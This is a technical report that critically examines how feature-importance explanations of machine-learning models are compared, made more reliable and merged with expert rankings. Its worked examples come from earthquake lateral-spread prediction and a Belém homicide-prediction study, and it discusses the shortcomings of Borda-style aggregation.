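Experts can also correct a model directly if its parts are open to inspection. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, did this for lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes wet ground slide sideways, often towards a river. Their data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the earthquake of 2011. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up one curve for each feature and one surface for each pair of features:

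$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad P(\text{spreading}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Anyone can plot a curve *f* and see how a feature raises or lowers the score. The curve for groundwater showed that water less than 0.7 metres below the surface reduced the predicted risk, although waterlogged ground should be more likely to slide. The model also predicted a lower risk where strong shaking coincided with shallow groundwater.

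Hsiao and colleagues selected the parts of the curves for groundwater depth and shaking strength that agreed with physics, and fitted a smooth curve to each that can only rise or only fall. They drew a step for distance to the nearest river, since a riverbank is either close enough to let the ground slide or it isn't. On the surfaces for pairs of these features, they replaced the areas that differed most from the new curves. They made no changes for elevation because nobody could say what its effect should be.

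| Test sites | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. Hsiao and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for the sake of physical consistency. Their example is site 2639, which lay 90 metres from a river, shook strongly and did not slide. The original model got it right because it scored the combination of strong shaking and a nearby river at −3.7, which counted towards safety. The edited model scores the combination at +3.2 and gets the site wrong, but the researchers consider its reasoning more trustworthy.

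The original model may have been right about these sites. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and 2 of them slid, compared with about 9 expected from the overall rate (calculated here). Something evidently protected those sites, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest it was a factor missing from the data, such as soil type. If so, the model used shallow groundwater in Christchurch as a stand-in for that factor, much as the hospital's model used the scanner. The physics can be right in general and still predict badly at these sites. The edited model should then do better in another city with different soil, but the researchers tested it only on sites from the same earthquake. If soil measurements exist, adding them to the data would be better than relying on either model.

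Even so, the study has an advantage over a merged ranking. The experts' beliefs changed the predictions, so the researchers could measure how much those beliefs reduced accuracy on the test sites. An expert's mistaken opinion that enters only the explanation doesn't affect accuracy, so it can't be detected from the test results.

### Choosing among equally good models

Experts may not need to edit anything if several models predict almost equally well. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EXAGREE*, search it for the model whose feature ranking comes closest to the one that a given person wants. They admit a model *M* if its error, or loss, is at most 5% above that of a reference model *M*\*:

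$$L(M) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(M^{*}), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

They point out that if an expert's ranking differs from the model's, no single list can match both perfectly, so an explanation of that model has to give up some faithfulness or some plausibility. Changing the model can reduce the conflict. In the hospital example, there may be another model that is almost as accurate but relies on lesion size and makes little use of the scanner. A faithful explanation of that model would also seem plausible to the experts.

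Li and colleagues tested the search on six data sets without human experts. Instead, they tried to match a ranking based on the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same data. The table gives the Spearman correlation with that ranking, first for an ordinary neural network and then for the model found by the search. They explained both models with a variant of the shuffling method.

| Data | Neural network | Model found by the search | Gain (calculated here) | Average gain reported |
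|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| GMSC (credit) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

With the explanation method held constant, the average gain is 0.08, and on three of the six data sets the gain is within Li and colleagues' margin of error. Their reported gains are larger because they average over four comparisons, one of them with a random order of features. Li and colleagues also prove that the search cannot satisfy every expectation. If every accurate model relies more on threats than on robberies, an expert who wants the opposite order will not find a model that has it. An analyst could learn from that failure that the data do not support the expert's order,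 at least among the models the search considered.

Plausibility is not a criterion for the explanation itself here, because the search changes the model and the explanation still describes whatever model it finds. But the search does reward models for how their explanations look. Suppose that the hospital's scanners also differ in image brightness, which the records include. One of the accurate models may ignore the scanner ID and use brightness to identify the scanner. Its ranking would have no scanner at the top, and experts who had objected to the scanner might well prefer it, although it relies on the same shortcut. Accuracy on the hospital's own patients would not reveal the difference, since both models predict well there.

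Selecting a model because it agrees with the experts also makes that agreement useless as evidence of what the model has learned. If an analyst trains a model without consulting the experts and its ranking then matches theirs, the match gives some reason to think that the model has learned what they know. If she picked the model from thousands because its ranking matched, the match shows only that her search succeeded. She would need other evidence, which in the hospital's case could come from testing the model at a second hospital with different scanners. A model that had learned to judge lesions should keep most of its accuracy there, but one that had learned to recognise the scanner should not.

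## Whether the rankings are reliable enough to combine

Merging or comparing two rankings makes sense only if each would be much the same if produced again. An analyst can test a machine ranking by using another explanation method, running the same method again, or training another model that predicts about as well. She can test an expert's ranking by asking other experts, or the same one again later.

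Data scientists often find that two methods give conflicting explanations of the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods conflict. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

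How much two lists disagree depends on the measure, and Krishna and colleagues propose six. In Belém, Eli5 and Skater rank the same ten features highest, in nearly the same order. Their feature agreement, the share of features that appear on both lists, is therefore 1. Their rank agreement, the share of features in the same position on both lists, is 0.1, because threats are the only match (calculated here).

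### Two methods on one model

Correlated features are one cause of disagreement between rankings, since a feature that nearly duplicates another can score high when shuffled but close to zero when removed. Another cause is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, robberies might raise the predicted risk only where there are some threats.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give a formal account of both causes. They describe an explanation method by how it hides a feature, what it measures (a single prediction, the variation in predictions or the model's performance), and how much of an interaction it credits to each feature involved. A method can add a feature to an empty set, which gives it no credit for interactions. It can remove the feature from the full set, which gives it all the credit, or it can share the credit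 out, as Shapley values do. If two methods differ only in this last respect, the gap between their scores for feature *i* is

$$\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\ge 2} w_S\,\Delta(S)$$

where Δ(*S*) is the effect that the features in *S* have only in combination, and the weights *w*ₛ depend on the two methods. Without interactions, every Δ(*S*) is zero and the methods agree. A second theorem traces the effect of different ways of hiding a feature to the dependence between features.

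Their example is the model 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*x*₄. The values of *x*₁ are spread around zero, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *x*₄ varies around whatever value *x*₃ takes. The table gives the average size of each feature's contribution under four methods, calculated for this report. The first three ignore the correlation between *x*₃ and *x*₄ when they hide features, and the last accounts for it.

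| Feature | No credit for interactions | Shapley values | Full credit | No credit, correlation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 1.20 | 2.39 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1.20 | 2.39 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| *x*₄ | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.02 |

Knowing *x*₁ alone does not help predict the output, because its effect can be positive or negative depending on *x*₂. So *x*₁ ties for last place in the first column and for first place in the third. The score of *x*₃ triples in the last column because *x*₃ also gives information about *x*₄.

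GRANITE reduces such disagreements by dividing the data into a few regions where interactions or correlations are weak and explaining each region separately. In the invented table of six neighbourhoods, C and D are the two with some threats. Shuffling, removal and Shapley values each rank the features differently across the whole table, but within this pair all three give robberies a score of 0.5 and the other features zero (calculated here).

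The theorems apply only to comparisons between methods that measure the same thing. In Belém, Eli5, Dalex and Lofo measure a loss of accuracy, while SHAP, Skater and CIU measure changes in the model's output. Some differences between their rankings may therefore remain no matter how an analyst divides the data.

### One method, run again

Many explanation methods involve a random step. The general-purpose version of SHAP fills in the hidden features from a random sample of rows, so two runs can differ even for the same model and the same case. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They ran SHAP five times on each test case, drawing a new sample of 100 rows each time. For each of the ten pairs of runs, they measured the distance between the two sets of contributions and the overlap between the two lists of top three features. They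 then counted the pairs that differed by more than a threshold, which they set by simulating random explanations.

Measured by distance, the share of pairs over the threshold rounds to 0% for every data set and model. The shares differ when measured by the overlap between top threes. The results below are for a neural network, which had the highest shares.

| Data | Rows | Pairs of runs whose top threes differ by more than the threshold |
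|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% |
| Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 24% |

Both measures can be right, because a small shift in contributions can reorder features that contribute almost equally. Suppose four features contribute 0.100, 0.099, 0.098 and 0.097 to a prediction. If each contribution shifts by 0.002 between runs, the distance is tiny, but any of the four may come first. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. On the two smallest data sets, the top feature stayed the same in 96–97% of runs, so most changes there were lower in the ranking.

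These results do not apply directly to the SHAP ranking in Belém. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues used a version of SHAP made for tree models, which doesn't sample rows in this way. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) ran that version ten times on the same input and got identical values. The Belém ranking also averages over many cases, which should cancel some of the noise. Eli5 is more susceptible to noise because it replaces a feature's values with random ones, so features with similar scores may swap places from run to run. An analyst can easily check this by running Eli5 twenty times and recording how often each feature changes place.

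### Models that predict alike

Thackshanaramana B also asked whether models that make the same prediction have the same explanation for it. The study used 24 public data sets and five kinds of model (a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, and logistic regression). It kept only the test cases on which all five models agreed, about two thirds of them, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs for each case. In 76.8% of these comparisons, drawn from 20 of the data sets, the two rankings differed on at least one of the top three features.

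In that figure, two top threes count as different even if they share two features. They shared none in 8.0% of comparisons. If two top threes were picked at random from 20 features, they would differ almost every time and share none about 60% of the time (calculated here). Models that make similar predictions therefore usually share some of their top three features, but seldom all three.

The Spearman correlation between rankings averaged 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana B concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. For 200 people whose income boosted trees and logistic regression classified the same way, the trees consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only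 in the regression's explanation.

Some of the gap may come from the explanation software, since the study used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the regression. When the study applied LIME, a different method, to all the models on five of the data sets, the gap between the two correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana B attributes the smaller gap to the fact that LIME approximates every model with a linear one. The models also differed slightly in overall accuracy, with logistic regression at 0.79 and the tree models at 0.82 to 0.83.

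In a further test, boosted models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave identical rankings, which Thackshanaramana B takes as proof that variation in training plays no part. However, the study used the algorithm's default settings, which include every row and column in each tree, so changing the seed should not change the model. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* varied the settings as well as the seed and found that rankings differed greatly between models of the same type. On breast-cancer data, explaining the single best model, which is the usual procedure, scored 0.38 for ranking stability, while averaging over many independently trained models scored 0.93. In such data, a tumour's radius, perimeter and area carry nearly the same information. Whichever feature the first tree uses gains an advantage that later trees build on, and the paper finds that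 adding trees to a single model makes the problem worse.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did when the data set was small, and less when it was large. Belém has 2,004 rows, which is closer to the small data sets, so the choice of forest may matter more than the randomness in the packages. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues repeated their analyses for the forests trained on the other six splits of the data, and offer the results with their code. Comparing each package's seven rankings would show how many of its top places are stable.

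### Does disagreement make a model hard to explain?

Before the homicide study, Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, compared the same six packages on 82 models, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model trained on each of 41 public data sets. They correlated the six rankings for each model and grouped the data sets by 15 properties, such as the number of features and the balance of the classes, to see whether the complexity of the data affects agreement between the rankings. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues took from this study the rule they applied in Belém, that a model is harder to explain when the methods produce different rankings for it.

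In one sense the rule is correct, because a user with six conflicting lists doesn't know which to trust. But Ribeiro Filho and colleagues also attribute the conflict to the complexity of the problem the model has learned. We can test that claim on the six neighbourhoods. The model there ignores assaults, so deleting that column changes neither its rule nor any prediction. The scores without it, calculated for this report, are as follows.

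| Feature | Shuffling | Removal and retraining | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Robberies | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

All three methods now rank threats first. The model is as complex as before, so the earlier differences between their rankings came from a redundant column in the data.

Methods can also agree on how to rank the features of a model that nobody can make sense of. If a model predicted a homicide whenever the number of threats was prime, every method would rank threats first and give the other features no importance, but this agreement would not help a detective understand the predictions.

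The rule can mislead in practice. For one of the 82 models, a gradient-boosting model of breast-cancer diagnoses, most of the correlations that Ribeiro and colleagues print are low or close to zero, so by their rule the model is hard to explain. But the data are a standard teaching example on which a simple linear model gets more than nine in ten cases right. Many of the 30 features are different measurements of tumour size, and this overlap is a likelier cause of the low correlations than any difficulty in the problem.

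Disagreement is more useful as a sign that something needs investigating. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for this purpose that shows three explanation methods side by side for one random forest. For each range of a feature's values, an expert can see whether the methods agree on whether it raises or lowers the prediction, and how many of the forest's rules use it. The display revealed conflicts between the rules and the other explanations in both case studies, which covered credit decisions and weather data. It doesn't measure how much the methods disagree, so users have to judge that by eye.

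### How far experts agree

According to Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, researchers rarely ask experts how important they expect each feature to be, because formalizing such knowledge takes so much work. There is therefore little evidence on how much experts agree. In Belém, the recalculated correlations between experts average −0.11, and three experts agree with one another but mostly disagree with the rest.

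A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows what such a figure means for a combined list. If the rankings of *m* experts correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of their average is

$$R = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

The reliability of an average ranking from *m* experts is the correlation to expect between it and the average from another *m* experts of the same kind. Six experts whose rankings correlate at 0.3 would produce a list with a reliability of 0.72. For experts 1, 2 and 5 in Belém, who correlate at 0.74 on average, the reliability is 0.89 (calculated here). For all six together, the average correlation is below zero, so there is no sign that adding more experts of the same mix would reveal a common order. These figures are rough because each correlation covers only the few features that both experts listed.

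The formula doesn't measure how consistent each expert is. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues asked each one only once, so some of the disagreement may arise because the same person might answer differently if asked twice. Asking them again a few weeks later would take little time.

### What the form asks

A police officer could give different answers to three questions: which crimes lead to homicide, which crimes would help to predict a homicide next month, and which crimes this forest uses. The Belém form asked for the crimes "most related" to homicide, which could mean either of the first two, so each expert had to choose between them. The form also asked only for crimes, although one of its 35 entries was the month. Only expert 1 chose the month, and ranked it first. Three packages also have it in their top tens. The other five experts may have thought the month unimportant, or they may have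 left it out because the form asked for crimes.

The merged ranking also depends on how experts divide their beliefs into entries. An expert who believes that quarrels lead to killings could list family conflict, marital conflict and conflict between neighbours in the first three places, which would give her belief 27 points. An officer who blames the drug trade has one obvious entry, drug trafficking, which can receive at most 10. Decision analysts call this splitting bias, the tendency to give a topic more total weight when a form divides it into several items.

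Each list was limited to ten features because comparing every pair of 35 would take 595 judgements, against 45 for ten. But an expert who had only four crimes in mind still had to fill six more places, which carry 21 of the 55 points on each list. The published form also lists entries alphabetically, and people choosing from a long list on a screen tend to favour items near the top. Showing each expert the entries in a different random order would prevent this tendency from affecting everyone in the same way.

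Alfeo and colleagues used a simpler scale in a study of tissue-paper manufacturing. They asked production experts and machine-data analysts to agree on whether each feature had low, medium or high importance for predicting the paper's bulk, and separately for predicting its resistance to tearing or stretching. The group gave the strength of the raw paper low importance for bulk but medium importance for resistance, so the rating depended on the target, as it should. With only three levels, the experts also don't have to invent an order among features they consider equally important.

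However, a rating agreed in a group doesn't show how much its members disagreed beforehand. One senior engineer may have persuaded the others, or everyone may have held the same view from the start. Alfeo and colleagues treat the agreed ratings as the correct answer and report that their explanation method matches them better than established methods do. This is evidence that the method's explanations are plausible to experts, but not that they are faithful to the model.

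### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation tries to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the most senior or confident person decide the result. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats for a few rounds, often until the answers stop changing much. In Belém, an expert who ranked homicide last would have read why others ranked it first, and might have realised that the others understood the question differently. Anonymity would be especially useful among police officers of different ranks.

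A Delphi exercise usually brings experts' answers closer together, but some experts may move towards the majority only because it is the majority. An analyst should therefore keep the first-round answers as well as the final ones. A changed ranking may reflect something the expert learned if she gives a reason for it, but if several experts move to the average without giving reasons, the narrower spread is no evidence that the list has improved.

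The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, brings experts together with a trained facilitator. The experts review the evidence, and each privately estimates an unknown quantity and a range around it. They then compare estimates, discuss the differences, and agree on what an impartial observer who heard the discussion could reasonably believe.

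This framework needs a quantity with a definite value, which "importance" is not. In Belém, the facilitator could ask how many of 100 months with unusually many threats in a neighbourhood are followed by a month with a homicide. A detective might answer 60 and think the true number is as likely to be inside the range from 50 to 70 as outside it. The analyst could repeat the question for other crimes, rank the crimes by the answers, and check every answer against the records. An expert whose ranges contain the true number about half the time has a good sense of how much she knows. These questions take far longer than dragging ten names into a queue, so they would suit a few disputed crimes better than all 35 features.

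### When agreement is evidence

Even if all of this worked and the lists agreed closely, they could still be wrong. In *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)*, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues acknowledge that differences between rankings cannot show which method is better. Similarities cannot show this either, because methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

SHAP gives much more similar results across repeated runs when it uses a K-means summary of the data instead of a random sample of rows. But when Hwang and colleagues tested the summary on the Give Me Some Credit data, 78–90% of the top threes differed by more than the threshold from those SHAP produced with the full training data. For one model, a decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. They do not call the difference an error, because the summary changes the quantity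 SHAP estimates. Still, an analyst who judged the two procedures by repeatability alone would have chosen the summary, even though its results were further from those with the full data.

Listing tied features in alphabetical order, as the Belém study did, can also create artificial agreement. Suppose two packages agree on which 20 of the 35 features have no effect, but each orders the other 15 at random. The full rankings correlate at 0.92 on average if both packages list the 20 alphabetically, but at only 0.74 if each lists them in random order (calculated here).

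The four Belém packages that rank the same three crimes highest could also share an error, because at least two of them change one column at a time and may be testing the forest on unrealistic combinations of crimes. An analyst could check the ranking on more realistic combinations by replacing a neighbourhood's threat count only with counts from months when its other crimes were at similar levels. If the forest's accuracy still fell more for threats than for any other crime, that would be better evidence that threats belong at the top.

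## What is lost when explanations are merged as ranks

A merged ranking can mislead even if every list behind it is reliable. ConeXi keeps only the top places of each list, converts them to points and adds up the points, and each of these steps discards information. The twelve top-ten lists from Belém are public, so anyone can calculate how much information is lost.

### What each place is worth

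Because ConeXi is a Borda count that stops at the cut-off *t*, a feature in place *p* earns *t* + 1 − *p* points if *p* is at most *t*, and none otherwise. With all weights set to 1, the score of feature *a* over *r* rankings is therefore

$$S_a=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\max\bigl(0,\;t+1-p_j(a)\bigr)$$

where *p*ⱼ(*a*) now stands for the feature's place in ranking *j*.

The score for homicide can be checked from its ranks. With a cut-off of ten, place *p* earns 11 − *p* points. SHAP, Dalex and CIU rank homicide fourth, Skater fifth and Eli5 sixth, and Lofo leaves it out of the top ten, so the machine explanations give it 7 + 7 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 32 points. The experts rank it 2, 1, 7, 10, 1 and 10, which adds 9 + 10 + 4 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 35. The total is 67, the score that Ribeiro Filho and colleagues report.

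The formula takes off one point for every step down the list, whether from first to second or from ninth to tenth. Nothing in the lists supports equal steps, and other scales are in use. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* divides 1 by the square of the rank, so first place gets 1, second 0.25 and third 0.11. On that scale, with equal weights, marital conflict would rise from 18th to seventh in Belém because one expert ranked it first, and bodily injury would fall from fourth to eighth (calculated here).

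### Who contributed the points

The formula also allows us to split each published score by source.

| Place | Feature | Points from methods | Points from experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| 2 | Robbery | 43 | 33 | 76 |
| 3 | Homicide | 32 | 35 | 67 |
| 4 | Bodily injury | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| 5 | Attempted murder | 9 | 35 | 44 |
| 6 | Drug trafficking | 15 | 25 | 40 |
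| 7 | Rape | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 8 | Month | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| 9 | Fight | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| 10 | Missing person | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| 11 | Traffic damage | 23 | 0 | 23 |

*(Points by source calculated here.)*

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues present the merged list as an explanation of the model. Rape ranks seventh with no points from the methods. Attempted murder ranks fifth, and all nine of its points from the methods come from Lofo. Traffic damage and abandonment of the home would rank fifth and sixth on the methods' points alone, but neither is in the merged top ten. A police department that used this top ten to decide which records the forest depends on would check the rape reports and overlook the traffic reports.

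Subtotals for the two groups still hide disagreements within each group. Experts 1, 2 and 5 gave homicide 29 of its 35 expert points, and the other three experts gave it only six.

### Where the list stops

Lowering the cut-off from ten to five keeps the same features in the merged top ten but changes the order below them. Marital conflict rises from 18th to joint 11th with family conflict. Only two experts give it points with a cut-off of ten: expert 3 ranks it first and expert 4 ranks it seventh. The lower cut-off removes expert 4's points, but crimes in the middle of several lists lose more. Traffic damage, which five methods rank between third and eighth, drops from 11th to joint 13th. With a cut-off of one, robbery would fall from second place to a score of zero, since no list ranks it first (all calculated here).

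Raising the cut-off gives the methods more influence, because their lists are longer than the experts'. With a cut-off of 35, each method would contribute 630 points and each expert 305, so the methods would account for two thirds of the points.

The shorter lists also make it unclear why a crime is missing. ConeXi gives theft zero points whether an expert considered it irrelevant, would have put it eleventh, or overlooked it on the form. It also gives zero points to a feature that a method ranks eleventh, even though the method's full ranking shows that the feature is not last.

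An analyst could instead assume that an expert is indifferent among the 25 features she left out, and give each the average of the remaining places, 23. With a cut-off of 35, every list would then be worth 630 points, and the groups would have equal influence again. But the assumption is wrong for an expert who would have put theft eleventh and noise pollution last. It would be better to ask each expert to mark the crimes she thinks have no connection with homicide. A crime outside her ten would then count as irrelevant only if she had marked it.

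### How an irrelevant feature can reverse an order

Suppose that three lists rank three features in the order A, B, C, and two lists rank them B, C, A. With a cut-off of three, A gets three first places and two last places, for 11 points. B gets two first places and three second places, for 12 points, and C gets 7 points. The merged order is B, A, C.

The analyst now discovers that C is a faulty column and deletes it from every list. Three lists have A above B and two have B above A, so A now wins by 8 points to 7. The order of A and B did not change on any list, and C was below B on all five. But C had widened the gap between B and A on the two lists that put B above A, and ConeXi counted the wider gap as stronger support for B.

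The same thing happens with the published lists. Homicide is third in the merged ranking with 67 points and bodily injury is fourth with 60. But seven of the twelve lists place bodily injury above homicide and only four place it below (Lofo's top ten includes neither). If these two had been the only features to rank, bodily injury would have come first. Homicide comes out ahead because the lists that place it higher do so by wide margins. Expert 2, for example, ranks homicide first and bodily injury eighth. This may mean that expert 2 considers homicide far more important, or only that the form included six other crimes to place between them.

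Voting theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), modern social choice theory, the study of combining individual preferences into a collective one, began with a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) lists the theorem's four conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one:

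- The rule must work for any combination of rankings.
- If every ranking places one option above another, the result must do so too.
- The order of two options in the result must depend only on how the rankings order those two.
- No single ranking may dictate the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. ConeXi breaks the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It nearly meets the second, but it gives two features the same score of zero if neither is in any list's top *t*, even if every list agrees on their order.

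Some rules are still better than others, despite the theorem. Kemeny's rule picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the lists. In the example, the order A, B, C has four disagreements, two with the lists that put B above A and two with the lists that put C above A. The order B, A, C has five and B, C, A has six, so A comes first, as it does without C. In Belém, Kemeny's rule would keep threats first and robbery second but put bodily injury above homicide (this report's calculation, with unlisted features ranked below listed ones).

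Kemeny's rule also breaks the third condition when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose four lists have the order A, B, C, three have B, C, A and two have C, A, B. Most lists place A above B, most place B above C, and most place C above A. Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the lists, at ten. But if the analyst deletes B, the rule places C above A, because five of the nine lists do.

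Even so, Kemeny's rule is less erratic. Deleting the feature in last place never reverses the others, because any better order for them would already have lowered the total number of disagreements. Under ConeXi, deleting the last feature, C, reversed the first two. But Kemeny's rule is harder to compute, since 35 features have about 10⁴⁰ possible orders and a program needs a clever search to find the best one. It also ignores how far apart two features are on a list, which helps if the distance only reflects what else was on the form but loses information if the expert meant something by it.

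### Several similar methods, several votes

ConeXi counts the closely related lists of SHAP, Eli5, Dalex and Skater as four independent votes. If an analyst averaged their points into one vote, then doubled all the methods' points so that the methods and the experts still had 330 each, the merged ranking would change (calculated here). Attempted murder would rise to fourth place, bodily injury would drop to joint fifth, and the month would fall from eighth to 13th. Traffic damage would enter the top ten.

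This version is not clearly better. It gives Lofo, whose list resembles no other, a third of the methods' influence. The change corrects an overcount if the four similar packages share an error, but it gives good evidence too little weight if they are right about the forest.

Software compatibility also affected which methods contributed to the merged ranking. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues left out LIME, Anchor and several other tools because their libraries conflicted with the rest. If one more shuffling package had worked, it would have added another list, probably with threats at the top, but not much more evidence.

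Alphabetical tie-breaking gives some features an advantage because of their names. Suppose robbery, slander and threats tie for places nine to eleven. In alphabetical order they earn 2, 1 and 0 points. In Portuguese the order would be reversed, with threats (*ameaça*) earning 2 points, slander (*calúnia*) 1 and robbery (*roubo*) 0. Giving each the average place, tenth, would earn all three one point. The differences are small, but they favour the same names on every list that has ties, so they add up where random errors would partly cancel. One point separates tenth place from eleventh in the Belém ranking, and Ribeiro Filho and colleagues do not report how many ties there were.

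*MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for correlated features, requires the analyst to fix a tie-breaking rule before seeing the scores. Alphabetical order meets this requirement and prevents her from choosing whichever order suits her, but it still favors features whose names start with early letters. The paper's guarantee of a stable ranking also assumes that few pairs of features have nearly equal scores. Where many pairs do, no tie-breaking rule makes their order informative.

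### What a place does not show

The most obvious loss is the size of each feature's effect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains a group of models that predict whether borrowers will default. Over 100 cases, the top five features account for 67.4% of all attribution, and it takes eight to reach 80%. The ranking would be the same if the first feature alone accounted for 90%, but a bank would then have much more reason to worry about errors in that feature's data.

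The same study compares SHAP with LIME. Their top tens share eight features, but LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranks eleventh in SHAP. If an analyst merged the two rankings with a cut-off of ten, home ownership would get ten points from LIME and none from SHAP. A feature that both methods ranked sixth would also get ten points, five from each. The merged score therefore does not show whether the two methods rank a feature differently or both place it in the middle.

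Ranks also omit direction. A detective may rank drug trafficking fifth because she believes that more of it leads to more killings. The forest may rank it fifth because months with many drug reports in the records also had heavy policing and fewer killings. These relationships run in opposite directions, but a merged ranking hides the difference because both ranks are the same.

Some researchers keep the direction of each effect by averaging signed scores instead of ranks. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines explanations of three kinds of model in this way. This is an improvement, but strong effects in opposite directions can average to zero and look like no effect, so an analyst would still need to print the separate scores.

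Scores from different methods are on different scales, so the analyst has to rescale them before averaging. *MESD* (2026) divides each method's scores by the sum of their absolute sizes. This brings back the problem of irrelevant features, where deleting one feature can reverse the order of two others. Suppose one method gives A, B and C the shares 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A averages 0.35 and B 0.30. If the analyst deletes C and rescales, the second method's shares become 0.33 and 0.67, and B overtakes A by 0.53 to 0.47 (calculated here). Averaging the original scores would avoid the reversal, but it only makes sense if they are in the same unit.

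Merging ranks also loses information about interactions. In the four-feature example from Herbinger and colleagues, *x*₁ ranked joint last or joint first, depending on how much credit the method gave for interactions. Merging those two rankings puts *x*₁ in the middle, which describes neither its effect alone nor its effect in combination. They propose dividing the data into regions, which keeps this information because the analyst can see where the feature matters.

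Finally, a ranking does not show what the method measured. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues consider the comparison of their six packages fair because all six produce a ranking, but the numbers behind those rankings may not mean the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then whether they hide features in the same way. If they compute different quantities, an average of their rankings is hard to interpret.

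### Explanations that do not fit in a list

Rules, counterfactuals, concepts and written reasons cannot be merged as ranks until someone converts them to an order of features. The conversion is easiest for rules. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* converts the rules produced by Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The paper scores each feature in a rule as one minus the share of cases that meet the feature's condition.

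For neighbourhood D in the invented table, the rule would be "some threats and many robberies". Two of the six neighbourhoods have some threats, so threats score 0.67. Three have many robberies, so robberies score 0.5. These scores give the analyst an order but drop the "and" that joined the two conditions, which was the main information about the model in the rule. The scores also depend on how rare each condition is. If more neighbourhoods in the city had some threats, threats would score lower, even if the model stayed the same.

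*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) derives its method for converting explanations into scores from stated conditions. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. One condition is that a feature that appears in no such set must score zero. This applies to robberies in neighbourhood F, where many threats are enough to guarantee the prediction. In D, the prediction needs both threats and robberies. Another condition is that a feature's position in the data must not affect its score. Alphabetical tie-breaking introduces this kind of arbitrariness. But even a conversion that meets every condition reports only how much a feature matters, not which of its values matter, so "many threats" and "few threats" would produce the same entry.

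Counterfactual explanations lose more, because an officer can't tell from an entry such as "robberies: second place" which change would alter the prediction. Concepts may not correspond to any column in the data. A detective who expects feuds between gangs to matter would have to divide that belief among threats, attempted murder and homicide, and nobody could work out from her list what she originally believed. A ranking of crimes also can't include an officer's written warning about one station's records. An analyst can attach the counterfactuals, concepts and warnings to the list as notes, but she can't add them to the score.

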